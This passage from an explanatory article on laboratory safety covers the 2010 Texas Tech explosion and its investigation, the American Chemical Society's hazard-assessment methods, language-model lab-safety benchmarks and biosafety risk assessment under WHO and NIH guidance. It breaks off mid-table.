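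Their worry about consistency was reasonable, but it didn't justify 10 grams. The two heating tests called for 2 and 10 mg. A third test, in which a hammer falls on the sample, needed several drops at 15 to 20 mg each, so ten drops would use 150 to 200 mg. Weeks told police that 50 to 100 mg was normally enough for everything, but this test plan may have been hard to fit within the limit, which would have been a good reason to talk to a PI.

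On 7 January 2010, the larger batch came out lumpy. The senior student put about half of it in a mortar, wetted it with a solvent and gently broke up the lumps with a pestle. He wore goggles but worked at an open bench with no blast shield. When he had finished, he took off the goggles and walked away, then came back without them to stir the compound once more. It detonated. He lost three fingers and suffered a perforated eye and burns on his hands and face. The first-year student was unhurt.

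### Why the small wet samples misled them

The students had found that small amounts of the compound would not ignite or explode on impact when wet. They assumed that a larger amount would also be safe when wet, and nobody assessed whether it would be.

A mistake about the safety of 5 grams is much more dangerous than a mistake about 50 milligrams. Keith Butler, chief chemist at an ammunition manufacturer, also told Kemsley that the lumps in the larger batch may have contained impurities that didn't show up in a 100 mg batch, or a more dangerous crystal form of the same compound. If so, tests on the small samples didn't show how the larger batch would behave. The students had learned how the wet compound responded to impact, but a pestle also creates friction, which can set off some explosives. A few trials without an explosion are also weak statistical evidence that even the next small sample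 won't explode.

The senior student may have made more large batches without incident than the board describes. A researcher in the laboratory told university investigators that the student had begun scaling up in June 2009, first to between 1 and 3 grams and later to 5. The researcher warned him that this was inappropriate, and the student reportedly answered that things were "just fine". The board's figure of 50 to 300 mg covers one compound in the last month before the explosion, so the two accounts may concern different materials. If the researcher was right, each uneventful batch would have made the student more confident, though it was little evidence that the next would be safe.

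### Two earlier warnings

The same research groups had two near misses roughly three years before the explosion. In the first, a student's reaction began giving off nitrogen with loud bangs. Another student suggested taking it out of its ice bath, which made the banging worse, and the first student fled in fear. The groups reasonably concluded that she should have stayed to inform the emergency responders, but they didn't address why she had no plan for a runaway reaction and was relying on a fellow student's advice.

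In the second incident, a student mixed up units and made 30 grams of a known explosive. The PI found out by asking at a group meeting how much there was, and immediately divided it into smaller, less hazardous quantities. The student who was later injured saw this happen, but nobody reported it outside the groups, and some later members hadn't heard of either incident.

In its slides on the accident, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked whether luck or some safety measure had kept the 30 grams from detonating. Nobody seems to have asked this at the time. Without an answer, a student could take the incident as a warning about large batches or as evidence that they were survivable.

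### What the board found at each level

The board analysed the explosion using the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model and found holes in every layer of protection. In this model, an organisation has several layers, each with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

The laboratory had no written procedures for making explosives and did not require protective equipment. Students decided whether to wear goggles based on how dangerous a task seemed, and several relied on ordinary glasses. The PIs made similar choices. Weekly meetings were mostly about results, and the PIs did not consistently review laboratory notebooks. Hope-Weeks told university investigators that she assumed the students were making the amounts she had specified and that she never checked.

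The chemistry department did not require graduate students to take the university's general safety class. Most had only watched a 1991 safety video for undergraduates, whose experiments have already been assessed for hazards. Casadonte (2016), who chaired the department at the time, recalls in *Changing A Culture* that its safety committee consisted mostly of untenured faculty and never met.

The university's safety plan had the same gap on physical hazards as the Laboratory Standard, so it required students to have a written procedure for using a carcinogen but not for making an explosive. A separate university policy on explosives covered training and record-keeping, but the laboratory didn't follow it.

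The university's safety office inspected the chemistry laboratories and frequently found violations, but often nobody corrected them. The office could not close a laboratory, and it reported to the vice president for administration and finance, who had no authority over professors' research. Some principal investigators thought inspectors were "building a case" against them, and said they could not "babysit" their students.

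The gap in the safety plan may have mattered less than it seems. The PIs had not read the whole plan, so they might well not have read a chapter on explosives either. Texas Tech University's *TTU's Ongoing Response* also says that an internal investigation found violations of more than 20 of the university's own protocols and procedures.

Homeland Security could have intervened through its contracts, which required committees to approve protocols in advance for research on human subjects, laboratory animals and recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources). The contracts did not require this for research on explosives, and they left researchers' safety to the university.

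Federal regulation offered little help. The federal Laboratory Standard doesn't cover employees of public universities in Texas, so Texas Tech had adopted it voluntarily. The board also found no comprehensive guidance on assessing hazards in academic laboratories. *Academic Lab Safety Under Examination* (Johnson and Kemsley, 2011) quotes Peter Ashbrook, who directed research safety at the University of Illinois and partly disagreed. He expected most universities to have some guidance on physical hazards already, since fires and explosions were the first things he worried about. But he agreed that researchers needed help with hazard assessment.

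### New limits on quantity

After the explosion, all the universities in ALERT voluntarily stopped laboratory work on explosives, for about 4 months at Texas Tech and up to 10 months elsewhere. ALERT set up a review board of outside specialists, three of whom visited Texas Tech in May 2010. They concluded that the university was ready to resume work (ALERT, 2010). By then, students had written procedures for their own experiments and taken safety training. Six of the seven students the reviewers met had also attended ALERT's new safety course, and they said it was so long and had so much irrelevant material that they lost interest. The reviewers agreed to prepare something more relevant to the students' work.

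The reviewers recommended that nobody make more than 500 mg of an explosive in one synthesis. They took this number from Navy guidelines, according to which 500 mg can injure a person but not permanently. Weeks thought 500 mg was still too much, and the Texas Tech laboratories limited initial syntheses to 50 mg.

| Amount | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 10 mg | Limit for sensitive explosives in one University of Utah group |
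| 50 mg | Texas Tech PIs' limit after the accident |
| 100 mg | Texas Tech PIs' spoken limit before the accident |
| 200 to 300 mg | What students took "very small amounts" to mean |
| 500 mg | ALERT's limit after the accident |
| About 5 g | Amount in the mortar |
| About 10 g | The whole batch, which nobody weighed |
| 30 g | The earlier batch made through a units error |

The old limit of 100 mg was lower than both the new ALERT maximum and the half gram that Michael Hiskey, a former Los Alamos chemist, told Kemsley he could make there, in a dedicated facility with blast shields. So the PIs had chosen a sensible limit, but they hadn't made sure that students knew it and kept to it.

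The students relied on their belief that a wet sample wouldn't explode. The reviewers assumed it might, and based the 500 mg limit on how much a person could be holding without suffering permanent harm.

### The recommendations and their outcome

In one of its four recommendations, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked OSHA to publish a bulletin on physical hazards in laboratories. The board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* records that OSHA instead revised an appendix to the Laboratory Standard, arguing that this would have more effect because universities use the standard to write their safety plans. The board accepted this and closed the recommendation in September 2013. The appendix is guidance, so the revision created no new legal duty.

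The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked the American Chemical Society for methods of assessing hazards in research laboratories, which led to the society's 2015 guide. In August 2015, the board closed this recommendation with the rating "Exceeds Recommended Action."

The other two recommendations were for Texas Tech, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board closed both as acceptable in June 2015. The first was to add physical hazards to the university's safety plan and verify that people followed it. The board noted that the revised plan of 2013 covers explosives, and that everyone working in a laboratory must complete training and a test on the plan. The second was to set up a system for reporting incidents and near misses. The board describes an online form, introduced in 2014, that accepts anonymous reports. A designated official must make sure that someone acts on them.

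The board criticised the Department of Homeland Security but made no recommendations to it. By 2011 the department had already added safety conditions to its agreements, including faculty oversight of students and independent expert review.

A closed recommendation means that the recipient responded satisfactorily, but it doesn't show that accidents became less frequent. In a discussion published by DCHAS (2020), the American Chemical Society's health and safety division, Casadonte said that things at Texas Tech "feel" different but that the university had not formally tracked how graduate students saw the changes. His slides also describe a later accident in the department, in which a vial exploded during a published procedure. The student was working in a fume hood with goggles, gloves and a lab coat, and had only minor cuts to the hands. This is encouraging, but it is one case and did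 not involve making explosives.

### Was the student to blame?

T. Taylor Eighmy, the university's vice president for research, told Kemsley that the student was to blame for "carelessness in the lab", though he also faulted the department and the university. There is evidence that the student was careless. Colleagues described unlabelled containers and a disorganised workspace. He carried explosives between buildings in glass vials, in a backpack or coat pocket, even though someone had told him that metal would be safer. Bomb disposal officers later removed vials from his home, and he said he had left them in his pockets by mistake. He had also seen a principal investigator become alarmed at a quantity of 30 grams.

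Some of the criticism is less fair. *The Accident*, a short account on Texas Tech University's website, notes that the student was working without a blast shield, but according to Eighmy, the laboratory didn't have any.

Mary Beth Mulcahy, one of the board's investigators, rejected the claim that the student was at fault. She told Johnson and Kemsley that "all of this would have still happened with or without him". The 30-gram incident supports her, because a different student made that batch under the same PIs. But her claim is too strong. At least one colleague recognised that the larger batches were dangerous and objected to them, so a different student might not have made the batch that exploded. The board shows more convincingly that the laboratory had no reliable way to stop a student who was careless or had made a mistake.

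### What a written assessment would have caught

The Swiss cheese model doesn't show which failures mattered most, and the board said it had not addressed their relative importance. But the board judged that general safety training probably wouldn't have prevented the explosion. The other failures can be judged similarly by asking what would have changed if the students had first written a hazard assessment.

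A written hazard assessment would probably have exposed some of the problems before the explosion. A form that stated the 100 mg limit would have removed any doubt about it, and a student who entered 10 grams would have had to explain why. Listing each test and the amount it required would have shown that 10 grams was far too much.

A form alone would have been less likely to catch the mistaken belief about wetting. The student sincerely thought that wetting made the compound safe, so he would probably have written "keep wet" under precautions and felt reassured. Someone with more experience would have had to read the form to catch the mistake. James Stine, who had led a high-explosives group at Los Alamos, told Kemsley that peer review was common in laboratories making particularly dangerous materials. One worker wrote up the proposed reaction, and another approved worker reviewed it for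 safety.

Even a good reviewer might not have foreseen the lumps, which appeared only after the students had made the batch. The laboratory needed a rule that students stop and ask when a product looks different from earlier batches. Butler said he would have removed the lumps and tested them separately.

Preventing other failures required supervision. The student knew what goggles were for and had been wearing them minutes earlier. The colleague who objected to the larger batches apparently never told either PI. A PI who regularly asked how much people were making, as one happened to do with the 30 grams, could have found out about the larger batches months earlier. Such supervision falls mainly to PIs. Kenneth Fivizzani, who chaired the American Chemical Society's health and safety division, pointed out that outsiders can contribute only so much when a laboratory's projects keep changing.

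Physical protection matters most when both the assessment and the supervision have failed. A blast shield stays in place even when someone takes off their goggles. For drop tests, Weeks's laboratory had a machine that kept the operator away from the sample when the weight fell. A quantity limit is less dependable because people have to obey it, although a laboratory can help by handing out starting materials in small amounts. Still, by the Navy's estimate, the student would probably have kept his fingers if he had been working with 50 mg, even if he had made the same mistake about the solvent.

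## Finding hazards by structured questions in chemistry laboratories

The students at Texas Tech had no method for working out what could go wrong with a larger batch. The American Chemical Society wrote its 2015 guide to give laboratories five methods to choose from. With two of them, job hazard analysis and what-if analysis, laboratories find hazards by asking questions about one piece of work. The guide adds HazOp as a way to generate more questions.

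### Who wrote the guide and what they wanted

Kimberly Begley Jeskie of Oak Ridge National Laboratory chaired the task force that wrote the guide. Most of its members worked at universities. They included Dominick Casadonte of Texas Tech and Peter Ashbrook of the University of Illinois. The Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation, provided money.

The task force first agreed on the qualities a method needed before researchers would use it. Jeskie's *Introducing the ACS Publication* (2013), a set of slides on the draft, lists five. A method should leave researchers free to do discovery science, help a principal investigator keep the group safe, fit into the research, be quick and easy to use, and be simple for an institution to adapt. The final guide added that the method should produce a record that researchers find useful and can share, and that it should cover many kinds of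 hazard.

It makes sense to put freedom first, because researchers won't willingly use a method that stops them following up an unexpected result. But most of the list is about whether people will use a method. Although the American Chemical Society said that a good method allows a robust analysis of hazards, the list doesn't require anyone to have measured how many hazards a method finds.

Laboratories are meant to combine the guide's methods. For example, a laboratory might use chemical safety levels, which sort work into four hazard groups, for an overview of all the work in a room. The American Chemical Society warns that these levels have limitations for complex, high-hazard or first-time tasks, so a principal investigator could add a what-if analysis for those. A broad checklist can also show which activities need closer study. A job hazard analysis can then refer to an existing SOP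 for a dangerous chemical instead of repeating its precautions.

In 2016 the American Chemical Society turned the guide into a website with examples and templates, according to The Synergist's *New Web Resource Focuses on Hazard Assessment in Research Laboratories* (2016). DCHAS told its members that the site held most of the original material in a form that was easier to explore. The society's summary page for the guide mentions no later edition. Some universities include the methods in their own safety materials. Kent State University's *Risk Assessment*, for instance, lists the society's tools and lets each laboratory choose the one that suits it.

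### Job hazard analysis

A job hazard analysis divides a task into steps and identifies what could hurt someone at each one. The people who will do the work should start the analysis, with advice from safety staff if needed. They first write down what they are going to do and why. Then they look for problems that others have had with similar work, using their institution's accident records, published procedures, and databases of incidents and near misses.

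To find the steps in a task, the American Chemical Society suggests watching someone do it or watching a dry run. Very detailed steps make the form too long, and very broad ones leave out parts of the work. For each step, the researchers write down the hazards, a risk level and the controls. A good description of a hazard covers where it could happen, who it could hurt, what would set it off, what the result would be, and anything that would make it worse, such as fatigue.

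The form ends with general questions, such as whether anyone could trip or get caught in something. The supervisor can add comments, and then both the supervisor and the worker sign. The researchers and their institution have to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the method doesn't set a limit.

The society recommends job hazard analysis for work that is new to a laboratory, and for work in which one simple mistake could cause a severe accident. The analysis depends on a list of steps, so if the researchers forget a step, they will probably miss its hazards too. Because the steps describe what people intend to do, it is also easy to leave out unplanned events such as a power cut.

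### What-if analysis

What-if analysis deals with such failures more directly. One person can do it for a simple task, but a team is better for anything complicated. The American Chemical Society recommends including people who have designed, run or repaired similar equipment, and people new to the work, who may notice things the others have stopped seeing.

The team needs to know which equipment and activities the review covers. Before the meeting, members receive a detailed diagram of the equipment and information about the chemicals, pressures, flow rates and running times. At the meeting, the researcher who knows the procedure best goes through it step by step while the others ask what could go wrong. A leader keeps the discussion moving and someone else takes notes.

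The questions fall into several groups:

- Human error: what if someone opens the valves in the wrong order?
- Utilities: what if the power fails, or comes back on by itself?
- Equipment: what if the glassware breaks during the reaction?
- Personal protection: what if liquid hits someone?

The team writes down an answer to each question, judges the probability and the consequences, and recommends a change if the risk is unacceptable. If the risk is acceptable, the notes should still include the question and "no action", so later readers know the team considered it. The leader usually leaves detailed solutions until the end because arguing about them can take a long time. The team then assigns each follow-up action to someone.

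The material a team works from also affects which questions people ask. The guide has a schematic diagram of a solvent-drying apparatus and a drawing of a rotary evaporator, a device that removes solvent from a mixture. The drawing makes the water connections easier to notice, so a team looking at it is more likely to ask about a wrong connection, which could flood several floors of the building.

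Before the review, the team should also agree on which dangers are too serious to leave to people's memories. The American Chemical Society quotes the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, who observed that people forget tasks they know how to do and want to do. More training won't prevent this, so an organisation has to accept occasional mistakes or change the equipment and the work.

### HazOp guide words and structured what-if

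In an open what-if analysis, people ask only the questions they happen to think of. HazOp makes the search more systematic by combining guide words with physical features of the process, called parameters. For example, combining "more" with "time" leads people to ask what happens if heating goes on too long, and combining "other than" with "composition" leads them to ask what happens if someone adds the wrong chemical.

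The guide reprints a matrix by David Leggett, a specialist in laboratory risk analysis. The matrix combines 13 parameters, including flow, pressure, quantity and stirring, with seven guide words: "more", "less", "no", "reverse", "as well as", "part of" and "other than". Some combinations are blank because they mean little. Temperature, for instance, has entries only for "more" and "less".

A laboratory can add a few of these questions to a what-if analysis or go through the matrix in a separate HazOp study, although a full industrial study is impractical for many new experiments. Combining "as well as" with "reaction" in the matrix gives "unexpected reactions", which a chemist making a new compound should worry about, but someone who knows the chemistry still has to work out what those reactions might be.

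Structured what-if analysis, or SWIF, is a compromise between open brainstorming and HazOp. The team has a set of headings, such as timing and amount, and asks questions beginning "What if" or "How could" under each one. The team considers the whole system or a large part of it, so it doesn't have to examine every parameter at every point. SWIF is a reasonable choice when an experiment is too complicated for an open discussion but the design isn't settled enough for HazOp.

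Leggett applied both methods to the Wolff–Kishner reaction, which removes oxygen from ketones. The reaction uses hydrazine, a highly toxic compound, and reaches about 200 °C. One question in the SWIF worksheet covers stirring that is too fast or too slow, which HazOp would treat as separate deviations. Both worksheets list a faulty temperature controller as a possible cause of a runaway reaction and give this hazard the same rating.

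This agreement is weak evidence that the methods are consistent, because both worksheets have the same author. The guide also prints only part of each worksheet, and the parts cover somewhat different steps, so counting the hazards in each wouldn't show which method finds more.

### An acid neutralisation analysed three ways

The American Chemical Society illustrates job hazard analysis with a common task, neutralising waste acid. A flask contains 350 mL of liquid made with 200 mL of glacial (almost pure) acetic acid, 150 mL of water, 35 g of potassium chloride and 10 g of zinc sulfate. The worker will add sodium hydroxide, a strong base that gives off heat as it reacts with the acid. There are four steps:

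1. In a fume hood, pour the liquid into a beaker and fill it no more than a third full.
2. Stand the beaker in an ice bath, start the stirrer and hang a thermometer in the liquid.
3. Slowly add 6 molar sodium hydroxide until the pH is between 5 and 9.
4. Let the liquid cool and give off any gas, then pour it into a labelled waste container.

The analysis lists vapour, spills and skin contact as hazards. It rates the third step, where heat is also a hazard, as a moderate risk and the other steps as low to moderate. The worker wears goggles, nitrile gloves and a lab coat, keeps a spill kit nearby and runs the base down a rod to prevent splashing. If the temperature approaches 90 °C, the worker lets the liquid cool. If the heat gets out of control, the worker lowers the front of the hood, leaves the room and tells a supervisor.

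Several of the most useful warnings are in the supervisor's comments at the bottom of the form. The supervisor says never to neutralise acid in the original flask, because its narrow neck could make the contents shoot out, and never to use solid base. The supervisor also notes that glacial acetic acid is flammable and that zinc sulfate harms aquatic life. Because of the zinc sulfate, the liquid can't go down the drain even after neutralisation, and the supervisor asks whether the laboratory needs to neutralise it. This teaching example shows why a second reader is useful, but not how often real supervisors notice such things.

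A researcher can examine the same task with a what-if analysis and then with the guide words "more", "less", "no" and "other than". The questions below apply the guide's lists to the four steps. The answers are illustrative and do not come from the guide.

| Method | Question | What could happen | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What-if | What if the stirrer stops and someone restarts it? | Unmixed base reacts all at once and releases heat suddenly | Stop adding base as soon as stirring stops |
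| What-if | What if the fume hood's fan fails? | The worker breathes acid vapour | Fit an airflow alarm |
| What-if | What if the base is too concentrated? | The heat goes into less liquid, which may boil | Have a second person check the label |
| What-if | What if someone seals the waste too early? | Gas builds up and bursts the container | Use a vented cap |
| "More" | What if the task needs more base than expected? | The beaker overflows | Calculate the final volume first |
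| "Less" | What if the worker adds too little base? | Someone handles acidic waste as if it were neutral | Measure the pH again after mixing |
| "No" | What if nobody adds any base? | The acid remains, but the reaction and its heat don't occur | Send the acid for disposal untreated |
| "Other than" | What if someone uses sodium bicarbonate instead? | The mixture foams and gives off up to about 80 litres of carbon dioxide | Keep only the correct base in the hood |

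The question about sealed waste matters even after work has ended, because containers can build up pressure and explode later. The American Chemical Society mentions reports of such explosions and cites them as a reason to wear eye protection even in an empty laboratory.

"More" is useful here because considering it requires calculating how much base the task needs. The acid contains about 3.5 moles, so neutralising all of it takes about 580 mL of 6 molar sodium hydroxide, bringing the total to about 930 mL. The one-third rule requires a beaker that holds only 1,050 mL for the original 350 mL, so a worker who followed it exactly could end up stirring warm liquid close to the rim. Stopping at pH 5 would take less base, but a 2-litre beaker would be a better precaution.

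"No" leads to the supervisor's question of whether to neutralise the acid at all. The liquid cannot go down the drain anyway because it contains zinc, so the laboratory might do better to send it untreated to its waste contractor, if the contractor accepts it. This would eliminate the hazards of neutralisation, although someone would still have to handle the acid.

Using several lists helps because a hazard that someone misses in one may come up in another. The lists overlap, so a base that is too concentrated could come up under human error or under "more". A good team might find all of these hazards without any guide words.

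The example also makes the method look easier than it is, because many students already know that acid and bicarbonate foam. With a new reaction, the guide words would still produce questions, but the team might not know the answers.

### Where the methods depend on judgment

The American Chemical Society uses the term "unconscious incompetence" for not knowing what you don't know. The Texas Tech students' belief that wet explosive was safe is an example.

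The society's main defence is to involve several people, including students, experienced workers, peers and support staff. It also recommends walking through the laboratory, building mock-ups and discussing past near misses, because a paper-only review may miss hazards. For more dangerous processes, it advises including more people with direct experience in the review. Principal investigators should defer to anyone who knows more about a hazard, even someone junior.

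This advice is good, but according to the same guide, the "team" for many laboratory tasks may be the one or two people who designed the experiment. They know the procedure best, but they also share the assumptions behind it. An outside reviewer is most valuable in this situation, but a busy laboratory is also most likely to do without one then.

Even a large team can miss a hazard. Its members may all make the same mistake if they learned from the same supervisor, and there may be no expert to invite if the hazard is new. The American Chemical Society therefore advises organisations new to hazard evaluation to assume that people don't know enough, and to proceed carefully on a small scale, perhaps with extra protective clothing. Using a small quantity limits the harm from any hazard the team didn't think to ask about.

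Two careful teams could also notice the same hazard but rate its probability very differently. Virginia Tech's *Flammable Liquid “What-If” Example*, a reprint of one of the guide's worksheets, gives a "very high" probability to a reaction becoming unstable if the power fails while a hotplate is in use. Most laboratories rarely lose power, so this rating makes more sense as the chance of an unstable reaction once the power is off. The American Chemical Society's instructions don't settle which probability to rate, because they refer to the probability of the answer in one place and the likelihood of the what-if situation in another.

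Missing information makes these judgments harder. In his HazOp worksheet, Leggett found no toxicity data for the ketone and assumed that it was toxic if swallowed. Yet he rated exposure to it as minor, the same rating he gave exposure to diethylene glycol, for which he had data showing low toxicity. Someone who looked only at the ratings wouldn't know that the ketone's was based on an assumption.

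### How to tell whether a review found enough

The guide lists questions for describing a hazard in a job hazard analysis and claims, too optimistically, that answering them will ensure that people identify all the hazards. Its warning a few pages earlier that people can miss steps and therefore overlook hazards is more believable.

The American Chemical Society suggests judging a what-if analysis partly by whether the team identified hazards that people would otherwise have missed. This doesn't show how many hazards the team still missed. The society also suggests investigating any later incident to find out why the team missed its cause during the review, but this reveals missed hazards only after something has gone wrong.

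A more direct test would be to give several teams the same experiment and compare their hazard lists with one prepared by specialists. This would measure how many hazards each team missed and how closely the teams agreed. Agreement alone wouldn't show that the lists were complete, because two teams with the same training could miss the same hazard. The specialists' list could also be incomplete, especially for an experiment that nobody had run.

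### Language models as a source of questions

Researchers have run a similar test on language models, which could in principle supplement a review team. A model can suggest questions at any hour and may draw on fields that nobody in the laboratory has studied.

Zhou and colleagues' *LabSafety Bench* (2024) tests this knowledge with 765 multiple-choice questions based on OSHA protocols and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios with possible hazards. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs*, a version of the same study, adds that the scenarios include 3,128 open-ended tasks that require models to identify hazards, assess risks and predict consequences.

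The researchers tested 19 models, eight proprietary and eleven with weights that anyone could download. Four of the downloadable models could also interpret images. The models did much worse on the scenarios than on the multiple-choice questions, and none scored above 70% on identifying hazards. They also put risks in the wrong order of importance and made things up.

Zhou and colleagues found that extra training on laboratory safety substantially improved the smaller models, but other advanced techniques were surprisingly ineffective. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary on the study, warns in its subtitle that retrieval (finding relevant documents and adding them to the model's prompt) "isn't a Seatbelt". Giving a model the laboratory's safety manual may therefore not make its answers reliable.

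The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2026, but the latest version of its preprint dates from June 2025. These scores are therefore a poor guide to models released since then, which may well score higher.

Researchers need to know which hazards a scenario contains to mark an answer, so the test mainly measures whether a model can recognise known hazards. Even a higher score wouldn't show whether the model would notice a hazard that nobody has thought of. The test also scores each model working alone, but a model that finds only half the hazards could help a team more than one that finds 90%, if only the first finds hazards the team missed.

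An "illusion of understanding" may lead researchers to trust unsafe answers, according to the study. A sensible precaution is for the team to write its own list of questions before asking the model for more. The team would then be less likely to treat the model's list as complete, and someone who knows the experiment could check each suggestion.

Other researchers are testing models for work inside the laboratory. In *LabShield*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark for models that interpret images and could plan or carry out laboratory work. They are concerned that a planning mistake around fragile glassware or hazardous substances may be irreversible. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) examines whether information about a scene's structure helps models spot hazards, in categories that include chemistry, biology and cryogenic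 liquids.

Such systems might detect an open bottle of solvent beside a hotplate. They would be less helpful for planning a new experiment, when there may be no equipment to look at and the most serious hazard may be a reaction that hasn't happened yet.

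## Assessing biological work with uncharacterised agents

Unlike a new chemical, a virus can multiply, so the harm it can do is not limited by the amount in the laboratory. If it infects a laboratory worker, that worker may pass it on to people who have never been near the laboratory. Biologists therefore rely heavily on containment, meaning the practices, equipment and building features that keep a biological agent away from people and inside the laboratory. They must choose the containment before work starts, sometimes without knowing how the agent affects people.

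### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Biologists classify agents into risk groups by the danger they pose to people, and containment into biosafety levels. Both scales run from 1 to 4.

| Number | Risk group (the agent) | Biosafety level (the laboratory) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doesn't normally make healthy adults ill | Standard good practice at an open bench |
| 2 | Causes disease that is rarely serious and often treatable or preventable | Limited access, with safety cabinets for work that could splash or create airborne droplets |
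| 3 | Causes serious or lethal disease that may be treatable or preventable | Controlled entry and air that flows inward |
| 4 | Causes serious or lethal disease, usually with no treatment or vaccine | An isolated suite with full-body suits or sealed cabinets |

When specialists assign a risk group, they consider how ill the agent makes people, how it spreads and how small a dose can infect someone, according to *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft policy from the US National Institutes of Health. They also consider the population's existing immunity, vaccines, treatments and the burden on hospitals.

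A group 3 agent often belongs in a level 3 laboratory, but NIH calls risk groups and containment levels "related but not equivalent". A risk group describes the agent and does not account for the planned work. Needles, airborne droplets, animals and large volumes of culture all make exposure more likely or more serious.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the containment needed for the same virus depended on the procedure. The World Health Organization (WHO) notes that rapid tests, PCR tests (which detect genetic material) and virus isolation took place under different containment. Some testing took place outside laboratories. Isolating the virus required stronger controls because it meant growing more of it.

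The facility and the worker also affect the decision. A safety cabinet gives little protection if its airflow has failed, and a new student may be more likely than an experienced technician to have a needle accident. Two laboratories can therefore reasonably choose different precautions for the same experiment.

### The assessment cycle in the two main manuals

The fourth edition of WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, from 2020, has a cycle of five steps:

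1. Gather information about the agent, the procedure, the facility and the staff.
2. Evaluate how likely and how severe the possible harms are.
3. Develop a strategy for controlling the risks.
4. Select control measures and put them in place.
5. Review the risks and the controls, and start again if something has changed.

Most work needs only WHO's core requirements, such as good technique, trained staff and protective equipment. Laboratories add heightened control measures, or use maximum containment, when the core requirements don't fully cover the risk, according to the *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2022) by ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals.

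The US manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, comes from NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Its sixth edition has six steps, and Stony Brook University reproduces several of them in its own guidance:

1. Identify the dangerous characteristics of the agent.
2. Identify the hazards of the procedure.
3. Choose a biosafety level and any additional precautions.
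4. Review the choice with a biosafety professional, a subject expert and the institution's biosafety committee.
5. Check that staff are proficient and that safety equipment works.
6. Revisit the assessment regularly.

The US manual's assessment cycle is similar to WHO's, but it leads to a numbered level plus additions, while WHO's leads to a set of controls for the particular activity. Laboratories moving to either new edition can use ABSA International's guides to the changes, which include *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021). The association warns against using these guides in place of the manuals.

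### Why WHO moved away from fixed levels

WHO's earlier manuals also used risk groups and biosafety levels. WHO concluded that this had misled people into believing that an agent's risk group directly determines the laboratory's biosafety level.

That belief can lead a laboratory to build an expensive facility for a quick test that exposes hardly anyone, or to feel reassured by an agent's low risk group while doing unusually dangerous work. WHO also expects case-by-case assessment to make better use of resources and give more countries access to laboratory tests and research.

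The change has drawbacks, because a number is easy to teach, inspect and write into a regulation. An inspector can check whether air flows inward, but would find it much harder to check whether someone judged likelihood soundly. Laboratories with little money have the most to gain from tailored controls, but they may have the fewest people who can do the assessment well.

NIH's draft would keep some fixed minimum requirements whatever the local assessment concludes. For example, researchers would have to use enhanced level 3 containment for any influenza virus that contains genes from the 1918 pandemic strain. NIH has not decided whether risk groups are still a useful starting point, particularly for genetically modified agents, or whether biosafety levels would serve better, and it is asking the public for views.

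### Defaults for unknown agents

An assessor can't look up the risk group of an agent that nobody has studied. Under the NIH draft, an agent's absence from the lists for groups 2 to 4 doesn't put it in group 1. The assessor has to consider the agent's known and possible properties and its relationship to agents that are on the lists.

An agent's known relatives are a sensible starting point for assessing its hazards, but relatives can differ in ways that matter. The viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19 are closely related, yet people with COVID-19 often spread it before they feel ill, which made it much harder to contain than SARS.

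Some engineered organisms combine genetic sequences from several sources and have no obvious parent. The draft requires assessors of these organisms to consider first the risk groups of the sources, then what each sequence does, and then whether the sequences might have a greater effect together. Assessors begin by assuming that every sequence will work as it did in its original host. If the combination could be more dangerous than its parts, they may choose higher containment until they know more.

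NIH also sets minimum containment levels when the effects on the environment are uncertain. A gene drive is a genetic element that spreads through a population faster than normal inheritance allows. An insect carrying one might be harmless to the person handling it but alter a wild population if it escaped. NIH (2024) amended its current rules to clarify the minimum containment for gene drive organisms, and the new draft sets it at level 2.

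A biosafety committee can tighten these containment defaults on its own authority. To lower containment for a group 3 or 4 agent, it needs NIH's approval the first time and must submit evidence, such as data showing that a modified virus can no longer replicate. NIH publishes its decision, and other committees can then approve the same reduction themselves.

This is a reasonable way to let evidence accumulate, but it can be slow. Researchers often have to work with an agent to learn whether it is dangerous, and under a strict default only laboratories with good containment can do that work. If the agent is causing an outbreak, the delay may harm patients.

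### An unidentified clinical sample

Suppose a hospital laboratory receives a sample from a patient with a severe respiratory illness who recently handled sick poultry. Routine tests have not identified a cause. This example illustrates the reasoning and is not taken from either manual.

The assessor first asks about the patient's symptoms, travel and contact with animals, and whether any relatives or nurses have fallen ill. The poultry make avian influenza a strong candidate, but the assessor shouldn't plan for that alone.

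The hospital next has to decide how much of the work to do itself. It needs a diagnosis, but it probably doesn't need to grow the agent, which would create more of it. Its laboratory could run only lower-risk tests and leave the rest to a reference laboratory with better containment. It would then adjust its precautions as it learned more.

| What the laboratory knows | What it does |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the patient's history | Uses level 2 with extra respiratory protection and doesn't grow the agent |
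| A nurse who treated the patient has the same illness | Stops and transfers the work to a higher-containment laboratory |
| The agent's genes resemble those of a dangerous virus | Treats it as that virus until there is evidence that it is milder |
| More tests for familiar agents are negative | Keeps the stricter precautions |
| A reliable test finds a common seasonal virus that explains the illness | Returns to the usual precautions for that virus |

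Each negative test makes a familiar cause less likely and an unfamiliar one more likely, so several negative results are not a reason to be less careful.

Diagnosing a patient isn't research, so NIH's rules wouldn't normally require a committee to approve it. The current rules cover recombinant and synthetic genetic material, so they also wouldn't apply to a scientist who later wanted to study the unmodified virus, although the institution might require a review anyway. Under the draft, NIH would have to set the containment level before a committee could approve the study.

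### What biosafety committees review

An institutional biosafety committee examines planned research at a university, hospital or company. The NIH Guidelines require one at institutions that receive NIH money for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The committee independently assesses the containment an experiment needs, and considers the facilities and staff training. Under the draft, it must have at least five members, including two from outside the institution who represent the local community.

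NIH (2025) announced that it would modernise the Guidelines, which it introduced nearly 50 years ago. NIH (2026) compares the existing Guidelines with the August 2026 draft in a table published with the draft. The table below lists the main changes, with examples from the Guidelines.

| Type of review | Current NIH Guidelines | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
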